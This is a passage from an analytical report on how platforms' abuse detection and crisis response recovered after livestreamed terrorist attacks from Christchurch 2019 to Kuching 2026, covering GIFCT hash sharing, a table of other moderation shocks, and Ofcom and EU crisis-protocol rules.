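The date of the first repair is worth recording separately because that repair can prevent most of the harm long before detection is back to normal. Suppose the platform in the worked example of a shock receives a million posts a day and needs 20 days to retrain its classifier. Until then, recall is 47% instead of 80%, so 5,000 extra abusive posts stay up every day, or 100,000 in all. If engineers add a rule on day 3 that raises recall to 75%, the daily excess falls to 800 and the total to 28,600, although full recovery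 still takes 20 days.

### Christchurch, 2019

Live-streamed attacks are among the best documented cases, because their early stages take minutes or hours and the companies came under pressure to account for them. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. According to the timeline in Rosen's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, the live stream drew fewer than 200 views and no user reports. The first report arrived 29 minutes after the stream began, and the video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it.

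Sonderby (2019), in *Update on New Zealand*, wrote that Facebook took the video down within minutes of hearing from the police. Neither account gives the minute of removal, but it must have come more than 29 minutes after the stream began, because the original was still up then for a user to report. AP later reported that Facebook took 17 minutes to remove the video, which is the length of the stream.

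That first report did not get priority either. Facebook reviewed reports on live video first, but it gave recently ended video the same priority only if the user chose suicide as the reason, and this user had chosen another. Rosen wrote that the company was re-examining this rule, which could be changed without labels or retraining.

In the first 24 hours Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 after they were posted. That means it caught about 80% of the known copies at upload, but these figures exclude copies it never found. Matching was difficult because there were many visually distinct variants, of which Facebook counted more than 800. Some people edited copies to evade detection, and others filmed a television or recorded their screens. Facebook added an experimental tool that matched the soundtrack when the picture had changed too much.

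Rosen gave two reasons why the classifier missed the original. It needed many thousands of examples to learn a type of content, and attacks like this one are rare. It also had to tell a real attack from harmless footage that looks similar, such as a live-streamed video game. If people start two million live broadcasts a day and ten a year show real attacks, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of broadcasts raises 73,000 false alarms for each attack. Reviewers have only minutes to find the real attack.

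In September 2019, six months after the attack, Facebook announced that it would collect first-person footage from police firearms training in the UK and the US. The announcement dates the start of label collection but not its end. The footage should help a classifier distinguish real guns from those in games, but would probably help less if an attacker used another weapon.

### Halle, Buffalo and the attacks of 2026

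On 9 October 2019 a gunman killed two people in Halle, Germany, after targeting a synagogue. He streamed for 35 minutes on Twitch, Amazon's live-video service, to about five viewers. Twitch then automatically published a recording, which about 2,200 people watched in the 30 minutes before Twitch removed it, according to The Washington Times (2019). Citi Newsroom reported that Twitch had not recommended the video to anyone, and that the company's investigation suggested people were sharing it through messaging services.

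Twitch was much faster in May 2022, when a gunman killed ten people at a shop in Buffalo, New York. It cut the stream within two minutes of the start of the violence, according to the state attorney general's findings, reported by BuzzFeed News. This is probably a real improvement on Halle, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 35 minutes for Halle are counted from the start of the stream. Viewers had still made copies, which the attorney general found on several other platforms.

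In May 2026, two gunmen broadcast their attack on the Islamic Center of San Diego over a private video call on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, so there was no public stream for a platform to detect. One person on the call used a second device to show it to someone on Discord, who recorded it, according to CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show*. Better classifiers at the big platforms could not have shortened this first stage, and the platforms could only look for copies afterwards.

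Facebook again carried a public stream of an alleged attack on 21 October 2026, in which a 16-year-old is accused of attacking a teacher with an axe at a school in Kuching, Malaysia. Koh (2026), in *Malaysian teen arrested after livestreaming alleged axe attack on teacher*, reports that the video lasted about 12 minutes and that the Malaysian communications regulator had it removed, but does not say when. Morden (2026), in *MCMC probes livestream of alleged teacher attack in Sarawak*, reports that the regulator opened an investigation and that a minister criticised platforms for failing to curb broadcasts of violence. Facebook's classifier may have flagged the stream before the regulator intervened, so the case provides little evidence of what seven years of extra training data achieved.

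### What shared hashes and protocols changed

After Christchurch, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), the industry body that keeps a shared list of hashes of terrorist content, created an emergency procedure. Its *Content Incident Protocol* required a real attack, a video by the attacker or an accomplice, a depiction of murder or attempted murder, and actual or inevitable spread on members' platforms. GIFCT's board decides whether to activate the procedure. Members then add hashes of the footage to the shared list, and each company checks its own platform and applies its own rules. In 2025 GIFCT replaced this protocol with a broader one for attackers' own footage, one of three types described in GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework*.

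Sharing mainly speeds up the collection of labels. Once one company has confirmed the video, the others don't have to find and confirm it for themselves, provided that the copies are similar enough to match.

GIFCT activates the procedure too late to affect the original stream. It did so about seven hours after the Halle attack began, roughly six hours after Twitch had removed the recording. Activation took more than two hours in Buffalo and about 13 in Kuching. Members exchange warnings before the formal decision, so companies learned of the incidents sooner than these times suggest.

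| Attack | Procedure active for | Visually distinct items that members added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buffalo, May 2022 | 26 hours | about 870 |
| San Diego, May 2026 | 46 hours | about 110 |
| Montreal, June 2026 | 34 hours | about 6 |
| Rome, September 2026 | 23 hours | about 42 |
| Kuching, October 2026 | 31 hours | about 826 |

The Buffalo figures come from GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022), the San Diego figures from GIFCT (2026), and the Kuching figures from GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026). The rest come from GIFCT's notices on Montreal and Rome.

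The hours measure how long the procedure stayed open, not how long recovery took. It stayed open longer for Montreal, with six items, than for Kuching, with 826. GIFCT decides when to close it based on the time since the attack and members' impressions of how many people are still trying to upload new versions, but its notices do not include a count of those attempts. The procedure also seems to end after a day or two whatever the scale of the incident.

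The item counts are also hard to interpret. An item is a cluster of nearly identical files, so the count reflects how many versions people made and GIFCT members found. GIFCT cautions that it does not show how many people saw or shared them. The similarity between Buffalo's 870 items and Christchurch's 800 variants is a coincidence, because about 740 of the Buffalo items were images and 130 were videos, while Facebook's Christchurch figure covered only videos.

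There is a good argument that sharing hashes shortens recovery, but GIFCT's notices don't measure this. The notices on the 2026 attacks give only the start, the end and the number of items. A useful measure would be how long a typical copy stayed up on members' platforms before and after the first shared hash. A handbook by one of GIFCT's working groups, GIFCT (2023), has a section on quantitative measures to track during an incident.

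Hash sharing also has gaps in coverage. TikTok, Snap and Roblox were not GIFCT members when the Buffalo video spread, and joined only in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). Hash lists also miss posts that only link to a copy, and in May 2022 GIFCT had not yet carried out its plan to share hashes of such links. Gore sites host thousands of videos of terrorist violence, and most let visitors download them or share them on social media, according to *Gore and Violent Extremism* (Fisher and Bradley, 2025). The San Diego recording circulated on such sites, so new copies can return to the large platforms long after the emergency procedure has closed.

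An outside check from October 2026 illustrates how long full recovery can take. TikTok removed 37 videos and seven accounts after campaigners reported them, according to GPAHE's *Following Intervention, TikTok Removes 37 Videos Linked to White Supremacist Attacks* (2026). Some of the videos recreated mass shootings inside a video game. These had no original file on a hash list, and a classifier trained to ignore games could have let them through. The check covers only what the campaigners found, so it can't be used to calculate a rate.

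Platforms are also getting more practice at responding to attacks. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 10 activations for attackers' own footage between January and mid-November 2026, compared with 11 under the older categories between October 2019 and May 2025, though broader criteria may explain part of the increase. Even 10 attacks a year provide very few independent examples for a classifier that needs thousands.

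### The other shocks compared

The other shocks have poorer records than the attacks. In the table, a dash marks a stage with no date.

| Shock | Measure that moved | First response | Back at earlier level | Quality of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German newspaper comments, March 2020 | F1 gap to the control classifier grew from about 0.04 to 0.10 | None (later experiment) | Not by June 2020 | Controlled test, one newspaper |
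| YouTube loses reviewers, March 2020 | Share of removals reversed rose from 0.7% to 1.4% | Same quarter | Not by June 2020 | Company figures |
| Instagram loses reviewers, March 2020 | Actions on self-injury posts fell 79% | Same quarter | July–September 2020 | Company counts, possible backlog |
| Hotlines and hosts in lockdown, March 2020 | Removals of known abuse pages fell 90% | – | Not by mid-April 2020 | One charity's count |
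| EU scanning law, December 2020 | Reports about EU countries fell 58% | Over 7 months (new law) | Not within 18 weeks | Large fall, clear timing |
| Messenger encryption, December 2023 | Reported incidents fell by 7 million | – | Not in 2024 | Good totals, inferred cause |
| Bluesky's Brazilian wave, August 2024 | Reports took longer than 40 minutes to handle | About 3 months (automation) | Appeals still late after 4 months | Company report |
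| Bluesky impersonation, November 2024 | 44 of 100 leading accounts had duplicates | Within 2 weeks | A third of duplicates left after 2 weeks | Small outside count |
| Amazon's mistaken reports, 2025 | "AI-related" reports reached 1.5 million | About 6 months after headlines | Corrected total in March 2026 | Strong, after human review |
| Meta's enforcement bug, late 2025 | Wrongful removals more than doubled | – | "Very brief", by Meta's account | Company statement, no dates |
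| Grok images, January 2026 | About 3 million images in 11 days | Weeks (UK speeds up a ban) | – | One outside estimate |
| EU scanning law, April 2026 | German tips did not fall | Immediate (companies kept scanning) | No loss visible | One country |

Only the Instagram row shows a company's detection figure falling and then recovering over several months, and the quarterly counts give just a range for how long that took. If the amount of self-injury content stayed level, the 79% fall means that actions were back to normal for at most about 19 days of April–June, so they recovered between mid-June and the end of September. Recovery therefore took roughly three to six months, or longer if the later count included a backlog.

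### What regulators now ask for

Regulators want platforms to do some of this work before a shock. In June 2026 Ofcom decided to add crisis measures to its codes under the Online Safety Act. Its *Crisis response protocol* (2026) defines a crisis as an extraordinary situation that seriously threatens public safety in the UK and that has probably resulted from, or will probably be followed by, a significant increase in certain illegal or harmful content. The measures apply to large services with at least a medium risk of harms such as terrorism, hate or threats, and to smaller services with a high risk of such harms.

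Each of these services should have a written protocol. It lists the warning signs the service will monitor, names a response team that includes senior staff, and sets out the steps the team can take, such as moving moderators, updating guidance or searching for keywords. Large services should also open a direct channel to the police during a crisis. When the crisis ends, or after 90 days if that is sooner, the service has to analyse how well the protocol worked. Ofcom estimates a large service would spend between £4,600 and £10,900 preparing a protocol.

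Ofcom argues that services without a plan lose time identifying a crisis and assembling staff. This is plausible, but Ofcom offers reasoning rather than measured recovery times. The Christchurch timeline gives some support, since Facebook took at least 29 minutes to learn of the video and only minutes to remove it. However, a service does not have to open the police channel until it has decided that a crisis is happening or likely, so the channel would do little to shorten the delay in identifying one.

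Ofcom's earlier proposals, from 2025, fit the Christchurch case better. DIGIT reported that Ofcom suggested services should let users flag a live stream that shows a risk of imminent physical harm, and should have moderators available at all times to act on it.

Ofcom's examples of warning signs include a rise in complaints and in the violating content that moderators find. In the worked example of a shock, both may stay level if the classifier misses the new abuse and users seldom report it. Ofcom also lists news coverage and information from the police or other services, which do not depend on the platform's own detection.

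Many of the shocks in the table would fall outside the measures. Ofcom excluded child sexual exploitation, fraud and self-harm because it considers them persistent harms that need routine work instead of a short-term response. It also declined to cover pandemics that lack a direct link to illegal or harmful content. A new wave of grooming during a lockdown, or of child abuse images from a chatbot, would therefore probably not count. Ofcom's reasoning is sound for the constant background level of such abuse, but it doesn't suit abrupt drift such as that of 2020, when reports to NCMEC tripled within two months.

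Ofcom acknowledges that a service that puts speed ahead of accuracy may remove more lawful posts, including journalism and political speech. It considers this higher risk likely to be proportionate because crises are rare.

The measures could take effect only after a parliamentary process, for which Ofcom gave no date in June. The UK government says services may take other steps instead if they can show that these work equally well. In May 2025, before the decision, the head of the police inspectorate said that the Act had "little or no bearing" on the real-time effects of online content during fast-moving disorder, according to Newswav.

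The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, has two provisions for crises, including threats to public health. Under Article 36, the European Commission can require the largest platforms to assess their part in a crisis and take action, initially for up to three months. The Commission can do this only if a board of national regulators recommends it. Article 48 covers voluntary crisis protocols, which platforms help to draw up and test in advance.

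In Britain, Ofcom can ask to see a service's post-crisis analysis, but the service largely decides what it covers and does not have to publish it. In the EU, a protocol under Article 48 must include a way to report publicly on the measures taken, how long they lasted and what they achieved. Such reports could show when a platform first responded and when its emergency measures ended, but they would show how long recovery took only if platforms also measured how much abuse they were missing before and after the crisis.
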